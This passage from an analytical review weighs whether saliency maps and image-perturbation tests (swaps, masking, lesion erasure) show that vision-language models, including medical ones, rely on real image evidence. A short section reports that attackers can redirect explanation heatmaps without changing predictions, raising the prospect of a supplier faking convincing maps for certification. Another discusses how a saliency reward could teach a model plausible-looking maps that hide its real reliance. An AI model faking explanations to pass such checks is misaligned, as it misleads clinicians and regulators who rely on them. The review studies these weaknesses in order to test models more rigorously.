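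The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM is neither complete nor linear. It has no baseline and sets negative values to zero, so its values do not add up to a difference between scores. Its averaging step also makes the value at one position depend on gradients at other positions. Grad-CAM could still fail for reasons the theorem does not cover.

Trained networks might behave better than the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on three sets of small images. They varied single pixels, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether five methods (integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) had predicted the change. All five performed close to chance. On tabular data, such as credit records, the three methods that work locally (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues did not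 test Grad-CAM. Single pixels are also a harsh test because one pixel rarely matters much, and a method might do better with a region as large as the heart.

A developer can get around the theorem for the question about the enlarged heart by using the counterfactual edit, the same X-ray with the heart shrunk, as the baseline. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in the margin. But the developer can get that number without a map, by running the model on both images and subtracting. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on altered inputs. They prove that this works for detecting reliance on a spurious feature, though it can take many runs. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, detecting a reaction more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

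### Maps altered on purpose

Misleading maps can be deliberate as well as accidental. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that an attacker can redirect the heatmaps of CLIP-type models towards irrelevant regions without changing the prediction, so the same prediction can come with a sensible map or an absurd one.

This matters more for certification than for debugging, because a developer inspecting their own model has no reason to tamper with the map, but a supplier whose product needs approval might. However, the experiments moved highlights away from the relevant region, whereas a dishonest supplier would want a sensible map for a model that relies on a shortcut. The experiments make that kind of tampering a reasonable worry but don't demonstrate it. Some of the altered maps could also reflect a real change inside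 the model, which may have reached the same prediction in a different way.

### What the argument leaves standing

People who use maps for inspection can accept nearly all of this argument, because a hypothesis needs much less support than a certificate. Canepa and colleagues show an example in which their model correctly identified a gastrointestinal image, but the map mainly highlighted some text in the bottom left corner. They suspected a shortcut. This map is no stronger as evidence than the one for the spine, but a developer can test the suspicion by erasing the text and asking the model again.

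*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a 2023 review, also considers saliency maps better suited to finding models that focus on the wrong thing than to providing real explanations. It gives the example of models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of them used features outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which usually means the patient is sicker.

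*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that saliency maps rarely separate the causes of a prediction from features that merely accompany them, and that a map that fits clinical intuition can increase misplaced trust. This is a serious problem for a clinician who takes the map as an explanation, but less serious for a developer who will check the map by editing the image.

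The sceptics' case is also weaker against some maps than others. If a developer makes a map by removing each region and recording how far the margin moves, the objection about small changes no longer applies. Printing the raw changes also answers the objection about the hottest spot. The objection about location remains, because such a map can show that the heart region affected the margin without showing that the model read the heart's width correctly.

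## The case for building maps that track the model's evidence

Many researchers who design explanation maps accept most of this criticism but treat the faults as fixable. One fix, MedFocus, hides named structures one at a time. Other fixes change how developers obtain the map, how the model learns, or what input the model can take.

### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026) presents a method of the same name that builds a map from the model's answers to a series of small questions:

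1. Cut the image into K horizontal strips and K vertical strips, usually with K = 8.
2. Show the model each strip alone and ask whether the queried object or finding is present, yes or no.
3. Turn the scores of the two answers into the probability of "yes", p = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no)).
4. Give the cell where row i crosses column j the value p_i × p_j.

The probability in step 3 depends only on the answer margin. On a two-by-two grid, row probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and column probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give the bottom right cell a value of 0.72 and every other cell 0.18 or less.

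An eight-by-eight map takes 16 runs of the model, while an occlusion test on the same grid takes 65. But using fewer runs can make the map highlight the wrong areas. If an X-ray shows one nodule at the top left and another at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get high probabilities, so the map also highlights the two corners with no nodule.

AnswerMap uses only the probabilities of the first word of each answer, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial model if the supplier provides those probabilities. *AnswerMap* shows example maps from one such model, GPT-6-sol.

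AnswerMap can also mark evidence that appears in two places, such as pneumonia in both lungs, because it checks whether a strip alone is enough for the model to recognize the finding. Occlusion can miss such evidence.

The model receives every strip with the same question and no information about the strip's position. If the wording pushes the model towards "yes", it does so for every strip, so it raises the whole map but cannot move its peak. As expected, a blank image gives a flat map. The wording can still influence the original answer, which the model gave after receiving the whole image and the question together.

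For questions about location, a developer can close this gap by ignoring the model's own answer and computing one from the map, as the average of the cell positions weighted by the cells' values. The map is then faithful by construction, because it determines the answer, but the answers may be worse. When Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, was asked to point to a described object in a photograph, it was right in 94.5 per cent of cases, while the location computed from its map was right in 67.5 per cent. For Lingshu-7B, a medical model that often failed to produce usable coordinates, the computed location was right more often than the model's own answer, in 57.7 per cent of cases compared with 46.7 per cent.

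### How AnswerMap performs in tests

When a model answers a question in words, researchers have to test whether the map is faithful by experiment. In one test, the model points to the queried object, and the researchers check whether the point falls where the map's values are high. On 800 examples with Qwen3-VL-4B, the map ranked the cell containing the point above a random cell 82 per cent of the time. Combining a three-strip and a five-strip grid raised this to 85 per cent. An occlusion map reached 65 per cent, and an attention map from the model's best layer reached 38 per cent, which is worse than chance.

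The map and the point are both the model's answers to the question of where the object is. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but it doesn't show that a "yes" to another question depended on that location. Occlusion may also score lower here because it isn't designed to measure where the model would point.

The deletion test is more relevant to evidential use. It covers the eight highest cells out of 64 with grey and repeats questions that the model had answered correctly. The questions are about text in photographs, and the figures are the percentage of answers that changed:

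| Model | AnswerMap's region | Occlusion's region | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.4 | 48.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.1 | 50.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 45.8 | 45.0 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |

For these four models, AnswerMap clearly finds regions that many answers depend on. Its lead over occlusion is small, at less than one percentage point (about three questions out of 400) on three of the models, so its main advantage is speed. On the smallest model it takes 0.41 seconds per map, compared with 1.80 for occlusion. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, covering the region that AnswerMap identified as the basis for each answer changed only 22.4 per cent of the smallest model's correct answers.

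*AnswerMap* also tests whether a strong peak means that the model needed the image. The researchers blanked the whole image and noted which correct answers changed. The peak's height predicted these changes no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explain that the height measures how firmly the model commits to a location, not whether its answer relied on the image. The peak's height therefore cannot identify answers that came from the wording alone.

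The peak does much better on questions about whether an object is present. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" to 4,006 such questions, 223 of them wrongly, and the peak separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUC of 0.833. Here the strips repeat the original question on smaller pieces of the image, so the map is a second check of the answer by the same model.

The method is less suited to the question "Is the heart enlarged?" A horizontal strip can show the full width of the heart and the chest, but a vertical strip one-eighth as wide as the image shows neither. The model would have to judge heart size from that slice, and might answer "yes" wherever it recognizes heart. The experiments on photographs suggest the same difficulty, because agreement with the model's own pointing fell sharply when the strips became very thin.

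### Rewarding saliency inside a box

AnswerMap leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot help a model that ignores the relevant region. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to train the model to use that region. Training requires a map for every response, so each map must take little compute. *Saliency-R1* produces the maps by splitting up the score of each word.

In a transformer, the vector that determines the next word is a sum of three parts: the vector the position started with, the outputs of the feed-forward networks, and whatever the attention heads bring in from each token. The last part gives every visual token p a direct, or first-order, contribution to the score of word t:

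c_p = Σ over layers and heads of α_p (v_p · e_t)

Here α_p is the attention weight on the token, v_p is the vector the head carries over from it, and e_t is the vector the output layer uses to score the word. The map shows the positive contributions and leaves out anything that reaches the word indirectly, for instance through another token. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient or perturbation methods may be more faithful, but their map uses numbers the model has already computed.

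The models write out their reasoning before answering, so the map also has to follow information through that reasoning. It multiplies the attention weights along each route from an image patch through a word of the reasoning to the answer, and it excludes direct attention from the answer to the image.

The training images come with boxes that mark the region people considered necessary for answering. Each response earns

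reward = accuracy + format + (saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image)

The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the format reward is 1 if the response has the required layout. A correct, well-formatted answer with 60 per cent of its saliency in the box therefore gets a total reward of 2.6, and one with 20 per cent gets 2.2. The model generates eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

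Gong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on about 273,000 worked examples and then applied this reward to 8,080 images with boxes. The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3 per cent in the original model to 30.1 per cent. A version trained without the saliency term reached 25.3 per cent, so the term accounts for a little under half of the increase.

The saliency term raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, SalBench, which tests whether a model can spot the odd one out among similar items. A model trained with the saliency reward alone, and no reward for correct answers, scored only 0.6 points below the full version, so the boxes evidently carry a useful training signal.

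### Did the reward buy more than plausibility?

A sceptic can object that this reward favours plausible maps. People drew the boxes, so a model gets a higher reward when its map looks right to people, whether or not its answer depends on the boxed region.

The objection is serious because the map omits the indirect routes. Suppose "yes" gets 1 point directly from the heart, 1 directly from a pacemaker and 4 by indirect routes. Half of the visible saliency is then on the heart. Nothing in the reward prevents training from shifting the pacemaker's point to an indirect route. All the visible saliency would then be on the heart and the reward would rise, but the pacemaker would contribute as much as before.

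Several of the experiments cannot show whether the maps track the model's evidence. One measures the rise in saliency inside the boxes, which the reward directly encourages. In another, a small user study, 12 volunteers rated ten examples and gave the trained model's maps an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the original model's. Both experiments measure the maps' plausibility.

Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests, which address faithfulness, and their map matched or outperformed established methods on most of them. On one set of photographs, removing the top 5 per cent of pixels in their map reduced the model's normalized confidence in its own response to 71 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for Grad-CAM. But they ran these tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before the saliency training. The results support the map as a description of an ordinary model, but cannot show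 whether it stays accurate in a model that has learned to produce good-looking maps.

Their noise experiment is the most direct evidence. They added random noise either inside the boxes or outside them and measured accuracy before and after. If the columns of their results are read so that heavier noise does more harm, the drops in percentage points were:

| Model | Light noise, inside | Light noise, outside | Heavy noise, inside | Heavy noise, outside |
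|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.9 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Trained | 16.4 | 8.0 | 25.5 | 15.4 |

The trained model's performance drops more than the original's when the noise is inside the box, which suggests that its answers depend more on the boxed regions. Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model became less sensitive to background noise, but on this reading of the results it did not.

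The experiment compares the trained model only with the original, not with the version trained without the saliency term, so the extra dependence could come from the rest of the training. Noise also degrades the evidence without removing it. To answer the objection, the researchers would need to erase the evidence for both trained versions and test whether the saliency term makes the answers follow the evidence more often.

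Accuracy also rose on a set of medical questions, from 73.1 to 75.4 per cent, but this does not show what the model's medical answers depended on. Boxes are also an awkward target for heart size, because a box that contains the evidence has to span the chest, and most maps of a chest X-ray would score well on it.

### Masking what the system used

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) builds the map into the reasoning process. Its system, DLR, adds a small module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes a statement that it needs to check against the image, the grounder uses that statement to guide its attention over the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model takes in before it writes the next step. The grounder's attention gives a separate map for each check.

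During training, the system receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 if the grounder's attention resembles that of a separate image-text model. Wrong answers receive no bonus, so that training does not reward attention that does not lead to a correct answer. The map is therefore trained to match another model's attention, which could also be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested the maps on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual details and the positions of objects. DLR answered 83.8 per cent correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5 per cent when they masked the regions the grounder attended to most, but only to 77.7 per cent when they masked the same number of random regions. The grounder therefore finds image content that DLR needs for most of its correct answers on this benchmark.

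The drop does not show that the answers depended on the grounder, because the language model also receives the whole image directly and masking removes the content from both routes. Without any grounder, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answers 79.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Leaving the image intact and replacing the 32 vectors with those from another image would separate the two routes. Random masks are also a lenient comparison for questions about small details, because most will miss the detail. Masks over other conspicuous objects would be a harder test.

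A medical system takes the idea of a separate lookup step further. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, designed an agent that starts with a probability for a finding such as cardiomegaly and can then consult an external tool. The tool returns a score and sometimes a region of the X-ray, and the agent updates its probability:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × tool's score

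With α = 0.5, an old probability of 0.4 and a score of 0.9, the result is 0.65. The log shows exactly how far the tool moved the answer, which no saliency map does. It doesn't show why the tool gave that score. When the tool returns a region, that region comes from Grad-CAM applied to a separate classifier, so the usual doubts about such maps apply.

Huang and colleagues masked the region in the 77 cases where the agent had adopted the tool's evidence. The agent's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470 (lower is better). They conclude that the evidence was causally integral to the agent's decisions.

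This result is too weak to support that conclusion. The paper reports no random mask for comparison, so the agent may have reacted to the masking itself. Even before the masking, the agent's Brier score on these cases was worse than the 0.25 that a program would get by ignoring the X-ray and always answering 0.5. It is also unclear what the region contributed, because the tested version used a score that the paper elsewhere describes as non-visual. In a separate test of the tool, masking its chosen region did not change the tool's score, because the tool moved to the next best region.

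### A guarantee about what the model cannot use

These tests estimate how much a model depends on a region. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) instead prove that a prediction cannot depend on certain regions. Their model is a small classifier that judges whether a lung nodule on a CT image is malignant. It takes no text, so it is not a vision-language model.

The classifier cuts the image into 64 patches and computes a gate for each one. A gate of zero closes the patch, which happens to about two-thirds of patches on a typical image. The open patches go through a Mamba block, a type of network that reads patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. The classifier then estimates six properties that radiologists use, such as how spiky the nodule's edge is, and computes the probability of malignancy from them.

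Researchers often treat a Mamba block's step size, which controls how strongly each patch updates the summary, as a sign of which patches matter. Parveen and Zia show that setting the step size to zero is neither necessary nor sufficient to shut a patch out, because its content can enter by other routes. The model does shut patches out if it both sets them to zero before the short convolution that mixes neighbouring patches and gives them zero weight in the final average. For a fixed set of gates, the output is then exactly the same whatever those patches contain.

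They checked the proof on 15 trained models by filling the closed patches with extreme noise or with the value for air. When the conditions held, no output score changed at all in any run. When they removed one of the conditions, scores changed by 4.1 to 6.7. The gates barely reduced accuracy when the model was trained with nodule outlines for half of its training patients. Without the outlines, the gated model did clearly worse than a model with no gates.

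The title calls this a certificate and not an explanation, and Parveen and Zia's own tests support that description. When they retrained the model with shuffled labels, its predictions fell to chance, but its gate maps were still as similar to the original maps as those of two properly trained models are to each other. The gates had learned where nodules are from the outlines, so they showed the same places whether or not the model could predict malignancy. The guarantee held even for the model with chance-level predictions. The gates were also worse than an attention-based method at ranking patches by importance.

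The certificate also holds only while the gates stay fixed. In use, the model computes the gates from the image, so a change to a closed patch can open it. When Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air in an earlier version of the model and let it recompute the gates, every closed patch reopened.

Still, this kind of guarantee can rule out an influence on the answer, which none of the other maps can do. If the gates closed every patch that showed a pacemaker, the pacemaker's appearance could not have affected the answer except by influencing the gates. Parveen and Zia point out that the same guarantee holds for any network that blocks the closed patches completely. In a vision-language model, the blocking would have to happen before the image encoder mixes information between patches. The simplest way is to delete the pixels before the model receives the image, although the silhouette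 can still reveal what was removed. The model could also still take its answer from the question.

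## The case for testing the model by changing the image

A model that takes its answer from the question will give the same answer whatever the image shows. The most direct way to catch this is to change the image, ask the same question and compare the answers. People who favour this approach argue that saying a model used evidence in the image is a claim about how it would answer if the image were different. If a model answered "yes, enlarged" because of the heart's width, it should answer "no" for the same patient with a heart of normal width.

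A test that changes the image proves more when the change alters little besides the evidence being tested. Removing the whole image alters everything at once. Erasing one finding and comparing the result with that of an equal edit elsewhere is more informative, because the comparison helps separate the effect of losing the finding from the effect of editing the image.

### Removing the image

If the model gives the same answer without an image, the question was enough to produce it. The model may still have used the image when it had one, because either the question or the image alone can be enough. If the answer changes, the model responds to receiving an image, but not necessarily to the finding in it.

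Lotfinia and colleagues included this test in a June 2026 audit, in which they asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the X-ray. One of the text-only systems, a version of MedGemma, answered 55.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Two of the vision-language models scored lower, at 47.9 and 46.6 per cent, although they received the X-rays.

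The text-only MedGemma answered "yes" to 92.6 per cent of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8 per cent on 452 questions where the finding was always present, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 100 per cent. It scored 46.4 per cent on 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers. A high score on a benchmark that mostly asks about findings that are present is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image.

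The drop in accuracy after the X-ray is removed is also a poor measure of image use. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three of the vision-language models either declined to answer or said "no" to every question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy then equalled the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. Two models that use X-rays equally well could therefore show very different drops because their default answers differ.

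Researchers have also removed part or all of the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on everyday photographs. Without an image, all seven performed near chance. But on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph, deleting a random 75 per cent of the visual tokens reduced two models' accuracy by only about 3 per cent. Those two models evidently need only a small part of the image to answer such questions.

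Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images in seven steps and looked for answers that stayed the same at every step. At the strongest blur, a person cannot make out the outlines of objects. On RePOPE, whose questions are similar to POPE's, about half the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90 per cent of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues require agreement at every step to rule out lucky matches, since independent guesses on a yes-or-no question would match seven times in a row only once in 128 tries. However, a model with a default answer doesn't guess independently. If it answers "no" whenever it cannot recognize anything, every correct "no" will stay the same at all seven steps, even if the model originally used the image properly to reach it.

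### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

A swap keeps a real X-ray in front of the model. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite label for the finding in question, so the correct answer reversed. They also tried a swap with the same label, which shows how often answers change merely because the patient does. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed:

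| System | Opposite label | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 59.5 | 17.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 |

The top four systems use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap made those answers wrong. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often whether or not the label changed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

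When answers change with the label, they must depend on something in the image that differs between patients with and without the finding, though not necessarily the finding itself. A model that detects enlarged hearts by looking for pacemakers would do well on this test. The direction of the X-ray beam could also help, since the sickest patients usually have their X-rays taken in bed, from the front. Lotfinia and colleagues checked whether beam direction explained the result by using 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view. For the top four systems, the difference between the two columns was still 16 to 34 percentage points.

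An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the new X-ray but misread it. The difference between the two columns equals the model's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement X-rays. Gemma-4-26B's difference of 31 points corresponds to a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 65 per cent. A model that relies entirely on the image but reads it badly will also have a small difference.

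The rates also varied widely between findings. The top four systems changed 67 to 92 per cent of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2 to 6 per cent. A hospital that wants to use a model for one finding needs the rate for that finding.

The swap needs no masks and no access to the model's internals, so any hospital with labelled X-rays could run it on a commercial model.

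### Hiding the region

To find out whether the answer depends on a particular place, researchers can cover that place. For the 452 questions where the finding was present, radiologists had marked its location with a box. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box, then separately blacked out an equal box at a matched position, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The percentage of correct answers that changed was:

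| System | Marked box hidden | Matched box hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Answers changed more often when the marked box was blacked out than when the matched box was, so at least some of them depended on what the marked box contained. Without subtracting the changes seen with the matched box, MedGemma-1.5-4B would look almost twice as dependent on the marked region. But the subtraction can overcorrect, because a mirrored box may cover further evidence when a disease affects both lungs.

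The image-only classifier's results suggest that an unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. The classifier receives no question text, and in the swap test its answers followed the label more closely than any other system's. Yet hiding the marked region changed only 6.3 per cent of its correct answers, presumably because the rest of the image contained enough evidence.

Two radiologists did something similar when they read 100 of these X-rays with and without the box. They were told that if the box covered the region they needed, they should judge from the rest of the image. One changed 38.4 per cent of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13.3 per cent.

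For enlarged hearts, hiding the box changed 48.0 per cent of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, 35.1 per cent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's and 3.0 per cent of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Inaccurate boxes are unlikely to explain Qwen3-VL-32B's low figure, because the radiologists who checked a sample rated every box for enlarged hearts as accurate. But an accurate box is as wide as the heart, so a model could in principle still measure the heart's width from the blacked-out area.

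Lan and colleagues asked models about objects that were present in photographs, then covered each object with either a mask matching its exact pixels or a box that also hid its surroundings. "Yes" was the correct answer only before the object was covered. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 99 per cent of the time on the original POPE photographs, 94 per cent with the mask and 84 per cent with the box. For Molmo-7B, the figures were 94, 67 and 46 per cent. The silhouette left by an exact mask may explain part of the difference between masks and boxes, but the rest of the photograph can still suggest an object hidden by a box, as a baseball player suggests a glove.

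They also measured the margin between "yes" and "no", which fell when they covered the object, even for many answers that stayed the same. Counting only changed answers therefore understates how much the models rely on the region. But the margin stayed well above its level without any image, so the rest of the scene was evidently still pushing the models towards "yes".

### Measuring smaller shifts

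Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, proposes a measure that registers shifts too small to change the answer. The method finds the region that the question asks about with an object detector and SAM, blurs it and compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after:

VSI = Σ_w p(w) × log(p(w) / p′(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of word w with the original image, and p′(w) is its probability with the blurred one. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is zero if the blur doesn't change these probabilities.

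Zhang ran this test on six vision-language models and three benchmarks, counting answers with a VSI below 0.05 as insensitive. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40 to 97 per cent of answers were insensitive. Qwen3-VL-8B was using the image, but often not the part the question was about. In a sample of 200 of its answers, blurring the relevant region left about 42 per cent insensitive, while blurring the whole image left only 6 per cent insensitive.

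The threshold deserves some caution because it can miss meaningful effects of the blur. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible words and the blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.45. The answer changes to "no", but the VSI is only 0.045, which counts as insensitive. A very confident answer can also lose a lot of support and still count as insensitive. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the margin drops from 6.9 to 4.6, but the VSI is only 0.007.

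This affects how to read Zhang's six most alarming examples, in which three models all gave the same kind of wrong answer with confidence above 0.99, and blurring the region left the VSI below 0.01. Zhang describes these answers as unchanged when the region "is removed", but the test only blurs it. In some examples, the models denied that a visible object was present, and a model that missed a sharp object would not be expected to detect a blurred one. In others, the models misread a colour, which blurring largely preserves. The examples do show that checking for low confidence would not catch such errors.

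Zhang argues that the models had the information but didn't use it. On 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier trained on the output of each model's image encoder could distinguish blurred images from clean ones 72 to 79 per cent of the time, while the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. This shows that the encoder registered the blur, but not that the blur removed the evidence for the answer. A blurred dog may still be recognizable as a dog, and then the answer should stay the same.

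In the X-ray audit, confidence was no guide to whether the model used the marked evidence either. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82.3 per cent for correct answers that changed when the marked box was hidden and 93.5 per cent for those that didn't. Some difference is expected, since answers with small margins change more easily.

### Erasing the finding

Hiding a region removes information, so the model can reasonably keep its answer. A counterfactual edit is a stricter test because it changes the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a count, such as a two-legged ostrich and the same ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly on 138 of the original images. On the edited versions of those 138, it repeated its original answer 131 times.

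Even here, the model might have failed to detect the third leg. To check, Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the count from the model's internal vectors at each layer. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a reliable classifier at a middle layer assigned the edited count a probability above 50 per cent. In these cases, the model had probably detected the edit but still answered with the number of legs ostriches usually have.

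Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object named in each question with an unrelated one. The correct answer was then always "no", but the models still answered "yes" to between 27 and 63 per cent of the questions.

Gurram applied the idea to medical images in a preprint of November 2026. The test uses 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion, taken from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed collection of CT and MRI scans. An editing program called LaMa removes each lesion and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The question, such as "Is there a polyp?", stays the same.

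Gurram tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the lesion was intact, they answered 83 to 89 per cent of the questions correctly. After the erasure, they still reported the lesion as present in 41.1 per cent (gemini-4-argon) to 61.6 per cent (gemini-3.8-flash) of cases.

If a model still answers "yes" after an editing program cleanly erases the lesion, the lesion was not necessary for that answer. If the answer changes to "no", the cause may be the missing lesion or marks left by the program. A model can also do well on this test by answering "no" to almost everything.

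### Erasing with a matched control

The Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) deals with both problems. It is the rate of denials and referrals after the erasure minus the rate after a control edit. For the control, Gurram moves the outline of the erased area elsewhere in the same image and runs the same program there, leaving the lesion untouched.

The share of claims after erasure and the gap together limit how often a model can have denied or referred a lesion that was still there. For gemini-4-argon, at most 58.9 per cent of the erased images can have led to a denial or referral. Its gap is 0.470, so it did the same for at most 58.9 − 47.0 = 11.9 per cent of the control images. The last column of the table gives this limit for four models:

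| Model | Lesion claimed after erasure (%) | ESG | Denied or referred after control edit, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-argon | 41.1 | 0.470 | 11.9 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 61.6 | 0.269 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5 | 0.146 | 79.9 |
| MedScope-4B | 9.6 | 0.758 | 14.6 |

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, show why the control matters. It reported only 5.5 per cent of the erased lesions as present, fewer than any other model in the comparison. But it answered just 14.4 per cent of the questions correctly when the lesion was intact. Its gap was smaller than those of all nine commercial models, which ranged from 0.269 to 0.470.

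MedScope-4B is Gurram's own model, which learned from erased images and control edits. Its training used LaMa too, so Gurram repeated the test on 125 cases with two editing programs that the model had not met in training. The gap fell from 0.752 with LaMa to 0.664 and 0.640, still higher than for the leading commercial models. (Gurram also proves a ceiling on how far abstention rules can raise the gap.)

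A large average gap can hide a complete failure on one finding. On X-rays from an outside collection, MedScope-4B missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Gurram traced the failure mainly to the very small number of pneumothorax examples in the training data. A new version trained on more examples detected 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

### What physicians saw in the erased images

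All of this assumes that the erased lesion is gone. Gurram asked two trainee physicians, each with one year of experience, to read 128 of the images without knowing which had been edited. They could barely tell which images had been edited, but they called the finding present in 35 of 64 readings (54.7 per cent) of images from which it had been erased.

Some of these calls were probably ordinary false alarms. Adding Gurram's counts for untouched images of patients without a lesion gives 23 false calls in 64 readings, or 36 per cent. The difference between 36 and 54.7 per cent still suggests that many erasures left signs of disease, such as swelling outside the erased area.

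Colonoscopy is the exception. The physicians reported a polyp in 3 of 12 readings of erased images and 2 of 12 readings of healthy ones. On the full set of 83 colonoscopy images, the nine commercial models detected 96 per cent of the real polyps but also reported 45 per cent of the erased ones as present. These results are the preprint's best-supported evidence that such models often answer from the question rather than from the image.

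For chest X-rays, the physicians reported the finding in 9 of 12 readings after erasure and in 7 of 12 readings of healthy images, so it is unclear from these readings whether the erasures worked. A model that reports a finding on an "erased" chest X-ray may be right. The commercial models reported 82 per cent of the 13 lesions that physicians still called present after erasure, but only 26 per cent of the 10 that looked clean. Ten images are too few for a firm estimate.

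The preprint has a single author, Gurram, whose own model ranks first. But Gurram publicly set the criteria for many of the checks before running them and published the models' outputs. A larger study with board-certified specialists is under way.

### Whether the effect goes to the right answer

A model can rely on a piece of evidence and still use it wrongly. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) introduces CROSS-Bench, a set of 28,000 multiple-choice problems, to test for this. It gives the model an additional observation, such as an enlarged crop of one object, and then changes the observation or the question. Unlike in an erasure test, the original image stays unchanged.

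In one example, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. The question asks for the colour of the boy's umbrella. CROSS-Bench checks three conditions:

- **Utility:** an observation of the boy's umbrella should make "blue" more probable.
- **Specificity:** an observation of the woman's umbrella should have no effect, since it is irrelevant to the question.
- **Ownership:** if the question changes to the woman's umbrella, the observation of her umbrella should make "red" more probable.

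Utility is the average of log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the correct answer without and with the observation. Specificity looks at how far the probabilities move when the observation is irrelevant or wrong, and takes the largest movement for each problem. Ownership compares two increases:

transfer = increase for the new answer / original increase for the old answer

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Suppose "blue" and "red" each start at 0.40 and a third colour has 0.20. The observation of the boy's umbrella raises "blue" to 0.70. After the switch to the woman, "red" rises to 0.55. The transfer is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, so half of the effect has moved to the right answer.

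A method can have high accuracy but low transfer. On 960 problems, one way of feeding observations to the model reached 84.58 per cent accuracy with a transfer of only 0.072. RIVET, the method the paper proposes, reached 83.33 per cent accuracy with a transfer of 0.651. The more accurate method would pass a simple test of whether the observation affects the answer, but when the relevant umbrella changed, most of the effect stayed with the old colour.

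The main ownership test changes the question and the observation together, so the new question alone could cause part of the increase. A second test keeps the new question fixed and varies only the observation. With RIVET, a relevant observation raised the log-probability of the supported answer by 0.229 on average, and an irrelevant one raised it by 0.022. This difference supports the claim that RIVET responds to whether an observation is relevant. The benchmark needs a fixed list of answers and a known link between each observation and one of those answers, which free-text radiology reports don't provide.

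### Objections

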